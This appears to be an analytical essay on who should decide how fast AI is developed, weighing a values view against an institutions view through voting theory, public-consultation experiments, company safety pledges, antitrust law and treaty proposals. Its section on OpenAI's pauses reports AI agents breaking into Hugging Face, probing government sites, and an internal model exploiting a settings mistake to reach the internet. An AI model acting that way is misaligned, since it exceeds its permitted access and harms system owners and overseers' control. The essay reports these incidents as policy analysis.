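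Estlund sees a deeper problem in two things Waldron seems to believe, that a reasonable objection defeats any claim to authority and that people can reasonably object to any account of what is fair. Together these imply that no procedure has authority, including majority rule. Estlund avoids this conclusion by counting some sincere objections as unreasonable, which Waldron dislikes doing to conscientious people. Within a democracy the problem may be manageable. But Rawls says that his theory is not addressed to people who reject constitutional democracy, and an agreement on AI would have to include governments that reject it.

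### The values inside a procedure

The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* points out that choosing any decision procedure also involves moral beliefs. For example, someone has to decide whether each person or each country gets a vote. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If everyone in the world had one vote, India and China together would have over a third of the total.

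People who are not yet born cannot vote. Gabriel notes that voters may care about their descendants but are likely to care less about more distant generations. An assembly could appoint trustees to represent people not yet born. Suppose 100 members vote 60 to 40 for racing ahead. If 30 trustees join them and 27 of those vote to slow down, the result becomes 67 to 63 for slowing down. The outcome therefore depends on how many trustees there are and what they believe. On some of Jones's assumptions, a trustee who wanted as many happy people as possible to exist could accept a much higher risk than one who only wanted humanity to survive.

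The size of the required majority matters too, because a high threshold favors whatever happens if no proposal passes. Suppose 60% of a world assembly wants to slow AI down, and any proposal needs 75% to pass. The race continues if slowing down requires approval, but stops if building more powerful AI does. Häggström's demand for the consent of a solid majority puts the burden of winning the vote on the people who want to build, whereas a treaty to stop them puts it on the treaty's supporters.

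Waldron does not think these difficulties make voting circular. He argues that people who use their present procedure to decide whether to replace it are not favouring it, because they need some procedure and this is the one they have. He admits that this does not always make the result legitimate. When only men could vote, they had no right to decide for everyone whether women should vote, but it did not follow that a king or a court had that right. He calls such a situation a "legitimacy-free zone", in which people can only hope that a legitimate system emerges. Women eventually won the vote and could judge what men had decided, but future people could not do this if the decision prevented them from existing.

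### A vote with no winner

Even when everyone agrees on who votes and by what rules, the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose three groups of equal size each rank racing, slowing down and stopping.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Race | Slow | Stop |
| Group B | Slow | Stop | Race |
| Group C | Stop | Race | Slow |

Group C's order makes sense if its members believe that nobody should build superintelligence but that, if someone is going to, a slowdown would only help the worst governments catch up.

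A and C prefer racing to slowing down. A and B prefer slowing down to stopping. B and C prefer stopping to racing. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, although each group's ranking is consistent. The groups don't have to be the same size, as long as any two outnumber the third. Condorcet also discovered such cycles.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda, because the option saved for the final round wins. If the chair first puts racing against slowing down, racing wins and then loses to stopping. If the chair starts with slowing down against stopping, slowing down wins and then loses to racing.

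Awarding points for each group's ranking does not solve the problem. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options get three points. Someone might then propose a clumsier slowdown, which every group ranks just below the original. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Slowing down now gets six points, racing five, stopping four and the clumsy slowdown three. Slowing down wins because someone added an option that every group thinks is worse than it.

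The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of this kind has some such fault. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

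Majority voting fails because its rankings can go round in circles, and the points system breaks the second condition.

Arrow's theorem shows that any such rule must fail for some sets of preferences, but not that the failures are common. If Group C ranked slowing down above racing, slowing down would beat both of the other options. Cycles like this one cannot arise when the options lie on a line, as speeds do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings. A rule could take account of how strongly people feel, but someone would then have to compare one person's fear of extinction with another's hope of a cure, which is a judgement about values.

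The theorem also gives no reason to hand the decision to experts or to an AI system. Three experts with the rankings in the table would run into the same cycle, and so would an AI system that tried to follow the majority on each pair of options.

### Who is "humanity"?

Some critics think this debate is irrelevant because nobody is going to hold a vote. They argue that a few companies and governments decide what happens with AI, and that both the values view and the institutions view distract from this. On this view, a plea for "humanity" to be wiser is addressed to people who have no say, and a well-designed treaty might only protect the position of those who sign it.

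In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), a philosopher at Durham University, argues that an AI system can only be aligned with particular people, to some degree and with some trade-offs. He borrows a framework from economics in which a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent". The agent can go wrong because it has the wrong objective or because the principal cannot see what it is doing. AI also raises the question of who the principal is, since the people who build or buy a system and the people it affects often want different things.

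His main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. It learns from arrest records, which depend on both where crimes occur and where the police have been. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime but one has twice as many patrols. The police will probably make more arrests there, so the software will send them back. The police department may be satisfied, while people in the over-policed district cannot inspect or correct the software.

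LaCroix treats power largely as control over information. As AI systems become larger and more widely used, they affect more people with conflicting interests, while fewer organisations have the expertise and computers to understand them. He contrasts these systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose narrow goal few people have reason to dispute. In *AI is not value–neutral*, Gong (2026) makes the related point that even if a company wants its chatbot to be neutral, someone has to decide what neutrality means.

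LaCroix proposes institutional remedies, including audits, liability, public consultation and ways for affected people to challenge decisions. His criticism therefore counts against designs that ignore who is in charge, rather than against the institutions view as a whole. His categories are also rather crude for a theory of power. He groups developers, regulators and ordinary users as "shareholders" and contrasts them with the "stakeholders" whom a system affects, although someone who pays for a chatbot has very little influence over the company that makes it.

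In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that new technology has often enriched the few people who controlled it, and that ordinary people shared the gains only when they had enough power to demand a share. Lords and monasteries in medieval England owned mills and required peasants to grind their grain there for a fee. During much of the early Industrial Revolution, British workers' wages rose far more slowly than output, until unions, the vote and new labour laws gave workers a larger share.

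Acemoglu and Johnson also explain how a few people's vision can prevail even when it is bad. Ferdinand de Lesseps became a hero by building the Suez Canal at sea level, and in 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris to back the same design for Panama. Engineers had warned that the mountains and rivers there required locks. About 20,000 workers died, mostly of disease, and the company collapsed. De Lesseps lacked judgement, but he could do so much damage because investors and politicians listened to him and not to his critics. Acemoglu and Johnson see a similar danger in the leaders of technology companies.

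Someone who holds the values view can reply that power explains who makes a decision but not what they decide. Leo XIV objects to a few people determining the morality of AI but still thinks it matters what those people want. Giving power to more people would not guarantee a good decision, since a majority might vote to race.

Defenders of the institutions view can answer that power depends on rules. Company law, patents and voting rights help determine who controls AI, and legislators can change them. The critics' best response is that powerful people will not change rules that suit them just because someone has drafted better ones. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore rely on organised pressure. Hollywood screenwriters used it successfully in 2023, without help from a legislature and without making the studios wiser. They went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that forbids studios to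 make writers use AI.

But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have some influence over their companies because those companies still depend on human researchers. They would lose much of it once AI took over AI research, the event they were warning about.

The critique from power also shows a weakness in the agreement test. A few leading companies might gladly sign a pact that slowed them a little if it also permanently kept everyone else out.

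### Asking the public

Several organisations have tried to give ordinary people a say. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles, and trained an experimental model on them. It did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less social bias.

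The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from the project about respect for disability rights. But the researchers had left out statements that divided the participants, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. They got a usable list partly by setting aside the disagreements that make it so hard to settle who should decide.

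OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, and compared their judgements with the published rules for its models. It changed some rules and rejected other suggestions. Meta, working with Stanford University, had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss how chatbots should behave. In all three cases, the company chose the questions and kept the final decision.

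Governments have done less. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes proposals for citizens' assemblies to draft the high-level principles that AI systems must follow. Belgium took an early step in 2024, when it convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in the European Union. The panel met over three weekends and produced recommendations, but European negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, two months before it began.

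Such assemblies can influence the law, as one did in Ireland. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee considered their proposals, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly worked because its advice went to a body that could act on it and then to the whole electorate. None of the AI exercises had a comparable route to a decision, and none gave its participants a vote on how fast anyone should build more powerful AI.

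AI might make deliberation easier to organise. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", which takes the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But a company that used such a machine to consult the public about its own products would control both the questions and the mediator.

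Gabriel has since put more weight on process, arguing in a talk at the University of Oxford that AI systems should follow principles that emerge from fair processes. LaCroix accepts that this could reduce conflict over authority, but doubts that it is enough. People with more expertise and better access to information would still have more influence over the process, and even fair principles could be badly translated into a machine's objectives. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and giving a model a written constitution all fail to make its answers legitimate on matters where people reasonably disagree.

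### When the same word means different things

Once the public has agreed on principles, someone still has to apply them. Companies train models on data in which people mark the better of two answers. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points to studies finding that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of cases. A company that adopted a public constitution would therefore still make many of the moral choices itself.

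The difficulty grows when principles are applied across countries. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts in 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. They asked each to define five common values of AI ethics (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) in the context of their own culture.

The experts often gave the words meanings that standard codes leave out. Several described privacy as something families or communities decide together, whereas privacy laws usually protect individuals. A company could therefore get valid consent from one person and still violate what a Māori community regards as its privacy. On fairness, one expert said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". Equal error rates would not satisfy someone whose village has no reliable electricity. On transparency,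 the experts wanted explanations that would help people judge whether to trust a system. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain and became reluctant to share their data when nobody could tell them.

Local governance is then based on the narrower meanings. An expert from Ghana complained that technology companies apply their own rules on nudity, although Ghanaian customs and laws are different. The experts wanted communities to help write such rules and control their own data, instead of commenting on a framework others had already written.

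Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these views are. Oguine and colleagues chose people partly for convenience, three of the 14 came from Bangladesh, and none came from China or India. The experts also spoke for communities that had not elected them. A farmer and a village elder might disagree about who should control the village's data, and a rule that gave control to "the community" would leave open which of them speaks for it.

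## What do the decisions of 2025 and 2026 show?

The people who run a few companies and governments have made most of the important decisions about AI so far. Some of their choices in 2025 and 2026 are rough tests of the two views. If values are the main obstacle, a company whose leaders care more about safety should behave differently from rivals under the same pressure. If the main obstacle is institutions, those companies should behave much alike, and should change course when the rules change or their rivals change course.

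### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy dating from 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025 it introduced the third level of safeguards, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons, and considered the cost reasonable. In February 2026, before reaching the more demanding levels, it withdrew the promise to pause.

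Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Second, the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety. Third, a company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

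The third reason does not justify the change by itself. The old policy required a company to stop if it could not protect a more powerful model, so the promise was meant for exactly this situation. The argument also depends on the premise that a pause by one company does little good while others carry on. An Anthropic executive made this point in an interview with TIME, which Semafor quotes, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

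Both views would have predicted this decision. On the values view, Anthropic kept its promise while doing so was easy and dropped it when keeping it might have meant losing its place in the race. On the institutions view, no company could have kept such a promise for long unless the others did the same. The promise required Anthropic to be careful even if its rivals moved fast. In the two-developer game, a developer would do that without the threat of a penalty only if it valued its rival's payoff as much as its own.

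The behaviour of other companies slightly favours the institutions view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a general retreat and reports that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. If only Anthropic had weakened its promises, its own priorities would be the obvious explanation. But AI companies hire similar people and depend on similar investors, so they may share values as well as pressures.

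By the agreement test, Anthropic seems willing to sign a pact, since its new policy lists measures that it thinks would manage the risks if the whole industry adopted them. But publishing such a list is easy, and the company can rewrite it at any time. It had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. A withdrawn promise makes cooperation on any later pact harder, whatever the reason for withdrawing it, because in an assurance problem each party is careful only if it trusts the others to be.

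### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement received more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

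Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, blames the company's values. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". But the organisers also write that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, as any company in that position would be if the institutions view is right. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That is mainly a charge of hypocrisy, which is hard to prove from the company's conduct because a sincere company caught in a race might act the same way.

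The signatories agree much less about what should happen instead. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, Tristan Harris, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Verdon and PauseAI would presumably disagree about an enforceable pact to slow down. The statement had no obvious effect on investors, who put more than $81 billion into Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever.

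### OpenAI stops by itself

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work on advanced models. This included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to secure its research systems and watch its models more closely. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper was published on 18 August. The company reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

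The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and followed a longer list of incidents, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An internal model had exploited a mistake in the system's settings to reach the internet. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. During the pause, the company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

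These pauses disprove the strongest form of the institutions view, that no company can ever stop alone, but they were short. Suppose a company made no progress while its rivals kept to the pace METR measured, with task lengths doubling every four months. After 25 days, about the length of the two pauses together, the rivals' models could complete tasks 15% longer than before. After a year, the tasks would be eight times as long. OpenAI continued some of its work, so it probably lost less than 15%. A company could recover from that, but an eightfold gap might leave it unable to compete.

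The values view can explain the pauses by saying that the companies' leaders cared enough about safety to make sacrifices for it. But it would not have predicted which company paused. Anthropic has usually been the more openly cautious of the two, and in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it argued that it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were solid. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had just had the accident, which gave it better evidence of danger and more to lose from a second break-in. A company that cared only about its profits might have paused too, like the frightened firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

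The pause happened without an agreement, so the agreement test is not needed to explain it. The test becomes relevant if OpenAI wants a longer pause. Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that consensus might be hard to reach.

A joint pause would also require companies to know what the others were doing. The Associated Press reported the second pause on 26 September, six days after it began (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A rival that wanted to match it would have started late. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, promising to do so "only when we are confident" that there were more safeguards. Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. On 22 October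 METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that tests AI safety measures, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Anthropic explained its February decision differently to different audiences. Its explanations appear in its own announcement, the executive's remark to TIME, and the company's comments to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost.

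| Audience | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Readers of Anthropic's announcement | Unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide |
| TIME | Competitors "blazing ahead" |
| Business Insider | "Heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation |

All of these reasons could be true at once, but the announcement does not mention a fear of falling behind competitors. Readers would blame poor tests and an unhelpful government if they saw only the announcement, and competition if they saw only the interview.

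A company may also have reasons that it never states. Siddiqui points out that in September OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training. No evidence shows that OpenAI paused for this reason, but an outsider could not rule it out.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he accuses both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His accusation carries more weight because he gave up his job, but it fits both the values and the institutions explanation. A company may put winning first because its leaders enjoy winning, or because they fear what a more careless winner would do.

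When a party can help write the rules, its requests often reveal more than its reasons. A party that would sign a strict pact, for example, should presumably want a strict law. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal safety bill, which then leaked. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

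Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how they could be written into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced and took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a compromise he considers unacceptable. Lobbyists do sometimes ask for less than they want because they expect lawmakers to refuse the rest. A later draft would be better evidence, since it would show whether Anthropic asks Congress for limits on pace.

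### An agreement that might be illegal

The bakers who agree to close on Sundays might be breaking the law in the United States. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and that can include agreements about opening hours. Car dealers in Detroit once agreed to close on Saturdays and some weekday evenings. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1989 that this illegally restrained trade, and an appeals court largely agreed. A concern for safety does not excuse such an agreement either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A by-law that closes both bakeries is usually legal, because a public authority makes it.

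AI companies face the same difficulty. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety with each other, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Competitors can make similar statements without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence than the statements themselves. Still, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against meeting with competitors.

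This case fits the institutions view best of all. The obstacle is a law that legislators wrote for ordinary markets, and they could change it without changing anyone's priorities. Altman's reply gives the values view some support, since a company that wants to be careful can publish its safety methods, test its models for longer or pause, all without a waiver. OpenAI has also promised to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". But Amodei's idea is to slow down on condition that the others do, which a company cannot do alone.

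Under the agreement test, we would expect a company willing to sign a pact to request a waiver, but we would expect the same of a company that wanted a cartel. The terms of the waiver could help to tell them apart. A firm that wanted less competition would gain little from a waiver that covered only the exchange of safety findings, with a government official in the room, and would push for one that covered release dates. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies what the government thinks they may discuss, but it would not stop customers from suing.

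### Values built into ownership

Anthropic has also tried to protect its values from its investors. Under the arrangement in its filing for the share sale, public shareholders have almost no control, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the votes, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

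Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this will not reduce that vote. A founder who owned 2% of Anthropic would keep 0.4%, but the founders together would still outvote everyone else. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the holding company, so five of the seven would have to leave. The Trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

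This arrangement is consistent with both views. It puts trusted people in charge and removes much of their financial reason to hurry, as the values view would suggest, but it consists entirely of rules, which fits the institutions view. The two views differ more about whether it will work.

The structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from competition with OpenAI or Google. The Trust was established in 2023 and was already in place when the company withdrew its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, in which case it shows only that well-meaning people under competitive pressure can reach the same conclusion as anyone else. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, relays the harsher criticism that the Trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

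A board's formal power can also have little effect in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's employees own shares too, and a board that stopped the company for a year would have to persuade them to stay.

The arrangement makes it clearer that the agreement test depends on the answer of Anthropic's board. The board could sign a costly pact without fearing that public shareholders would vote it out, but it could also refuse a pact that nearly everybody else wanted. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objects partly to this second possibility when it describes an attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good".

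### Mathematicians dispute the goal

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, a practice that no slowdown would fix. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that this practice harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real goal, understanding.

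The values view would have predicted a dispute like this, because the parties want different things from mathematics. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation always has a solution may want something different again, and be content with a proof that nobody understands. If every AI company agreed to work at half the speed, they would solve the same problems a few years later, and the mathematicians would have the same complaint.

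But part of the dispute is about facts. The medallists could be right that solving problems without explaining the solutions damages later research, and there is a precedent involving a human mathematician. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Other researchers left the field, partly because they thought he would leave little to solve, although many good questions remained. He later spent much more time helping others understand his ideas.

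Institutions also helped create the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its Millennium Prize problems, and universities have long rewarded whoever proves a result first. Companies that try to prove famous theorems are pursuing a goal that mathematicians themselves made prestigious. Journals and prize committees could give more credit for clear explanations, but their members would first have to value them more.

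### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

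On the institutions view, the conference's consensus rule can explain the delay, because it lets any one government block a decision that all the others support. On the values view, the rule only gives unwilling governments a convenient way to refuse. The history of landmines is some help in choosing between these explanations, because governments negotiated over mines both with and without a consensus rule.

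In 1996 the same forum produced only weak limits on landmines because its consensus rule prevented a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and about 14 months later, in December 1997, they had a treaty banning anti-personnel mines ready to sign in Ottawa. More than 160 countries eventually joined. Changing the procedure made the treaty possible, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the change did not make the most powerful governments want a ban.

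The agreement test here is whether the United States and Russia would accept binding rules on autonomous weapons if they were certain that everyone would obey. Their public positions do not show this directly. Fear of cheating would be reasonable, because a drone that waits for a human's permission can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. But a government worried only about cheating would probably ask for inspections and tougher penalties. A government that asks instead for a text that binds nobody seems to want to keep its own freedom to build the weapons, though it might also think that adequate inspection is impossible.

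Even governments that want a ban may abandon it if a dangerous neighbour has not joined it. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They had kept to it for years, but said the military threat from Russia had changed their minds.

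## Which policies follow from each view?

Proposals for AI divide by whether they treat the dilemma as a problem of values or of institutions. Proposals to bring Finland back into the landmine treaty would divide in the same way. Someone who saw a problem of values could try to persuade Finns that mines are wrong whatever the threat from Russia. Someone who thought an institution was missing could propose a security guarantee strong enough to replace the mines.

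| Measure | Who acts | How soon it could work | What success looks like | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutions view* | | | | |
| Licences for large training runs | Legislators, a regulator | 2–4 years | No company starts a dangerous run without approval | The regulator cannot tell which runs are dangerous |
| Independent audits | Legislators, auditors | 1–2 years | Outsiders catch broken promises | The promises were weak, or the auditor wants to keep the client |
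| Liability for harm | Courts, legislators | 2–5 years | Companies take care because accidents cost them more | The damage exceeds what the company owns |
| Incident reporting | Companies, a regulator | Months | One company's near miss warns the others | Companies report little, or nobody acts on the reports |
| Verification of computing power | Governments, chip makers | 1–5 years | Rivals can check what each other's chips are doing | Governments hide chips, or developers learn to need fewer |
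| Treaties | Governments | 1–10 years | Rivals slow down together | A major power stays out or leaves |
| Safe channels between firms | Antitrust authorities, firms | Months | Firms warn one another and agree on precautions | Firms use the channel to limit competition |
| *Values view* | | | | |
| Funding different research first | Governments, donors, boards | Years | Safety and medicine advance ahead of general capability | Researchers relabel their old projects |
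| Refusing some goals outright | Boards, researchers | At once | Nobody competent will pursue the goal | Someone else pursues it |
| Public deliberation | Governments, citizens | 1–2 years | Decisions follow what informed people want | Nobody with power has to act on the advice |
| Education | Schools, universities | Over 10 years | Voters and engineers judge goals better | Powerful AI arrives first |
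| Professional norms | Engineers and their associations | 5–10 years | Engineers refuse reckless work and colleagues back them | Employers hire people who don't refuse |
| Principles written for AI models | AI companies | Months | Models decline harmful tasks and help people think | The principles are bad, or training fails to instil them |

The times are rough estimates based on similar cases. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, but Illinois's auditors will start work almost 18 months after their law was signed. The landmine treaty took governments about 14 months to negotiate, and START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years, on and off.

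The values-based measures that could work fastest depend on very few people. A company can rewrite its models' principles within months, and a board can refuse a project immediately, but the next board can reverse either decision. Education reaches far more people but takes longer, since children who start school in 2027 will not vote until about 2040.

Professional norms usually need an institution to support them. A structural engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge is in a strong position where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, because anyone else who signed would risk losing their licence. AI engineers have no such protection, so a laboratory can replace someone who objects to a training run with someone who doesn't.

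Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a training run with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it a hundredth of the incentive for caution that it should have. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

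### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The full text appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree "that it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". One signatory explained in Asia Times that this is a call for a ban, whereas a 2023 open letter asked for a temporary pause.

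The words "will be done" make the condition about science partly a forecast of how people will behave. Researchers might agree that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely, but still doubt that laboratories in a race would take enough care. In that case, lifting the ban would require both a safe method and someone to make every developer use it.

Public buy-in is mainly about values, since people could believe that superintelligence was safe and still not want it. A comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proved safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% may include both people who would accept superhuman AI once scientists agreed it was safe and people who, like Rowson, would still oppose it because they think the goal itself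 is wrong.

Both conditions need institutions to apply them, but the statement doesn't name any. Someone has to decide when scientists agree, which countries' publics count and how much support is "strong". If 70% of Americans and 40% of Indians were in favour, two signatories could disagree about whether the condition had been met. Someone would also have to stop a country that lifted the ban on its own.

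Leaving all this out made the statement easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The signatories pass the agreement test, but few of them run the companies and governments that would have to comply.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have tried to design the missing institutions. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They published their proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website.

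They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer could use up to 10²² operations freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to report the run in advance and accept monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times this ceiling, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

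Governments would also have 120 days to move large groups of AI chips to sites that inspectors can visit. A group is large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone cheating with one unmonitored group of 16 H100s, running at full speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

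This protection lasts only if training methods stop improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a related proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a training run that would take the cheat two years with today's methods could take 81 days after two years of progress, and nine days after four. Both proposals therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview them.

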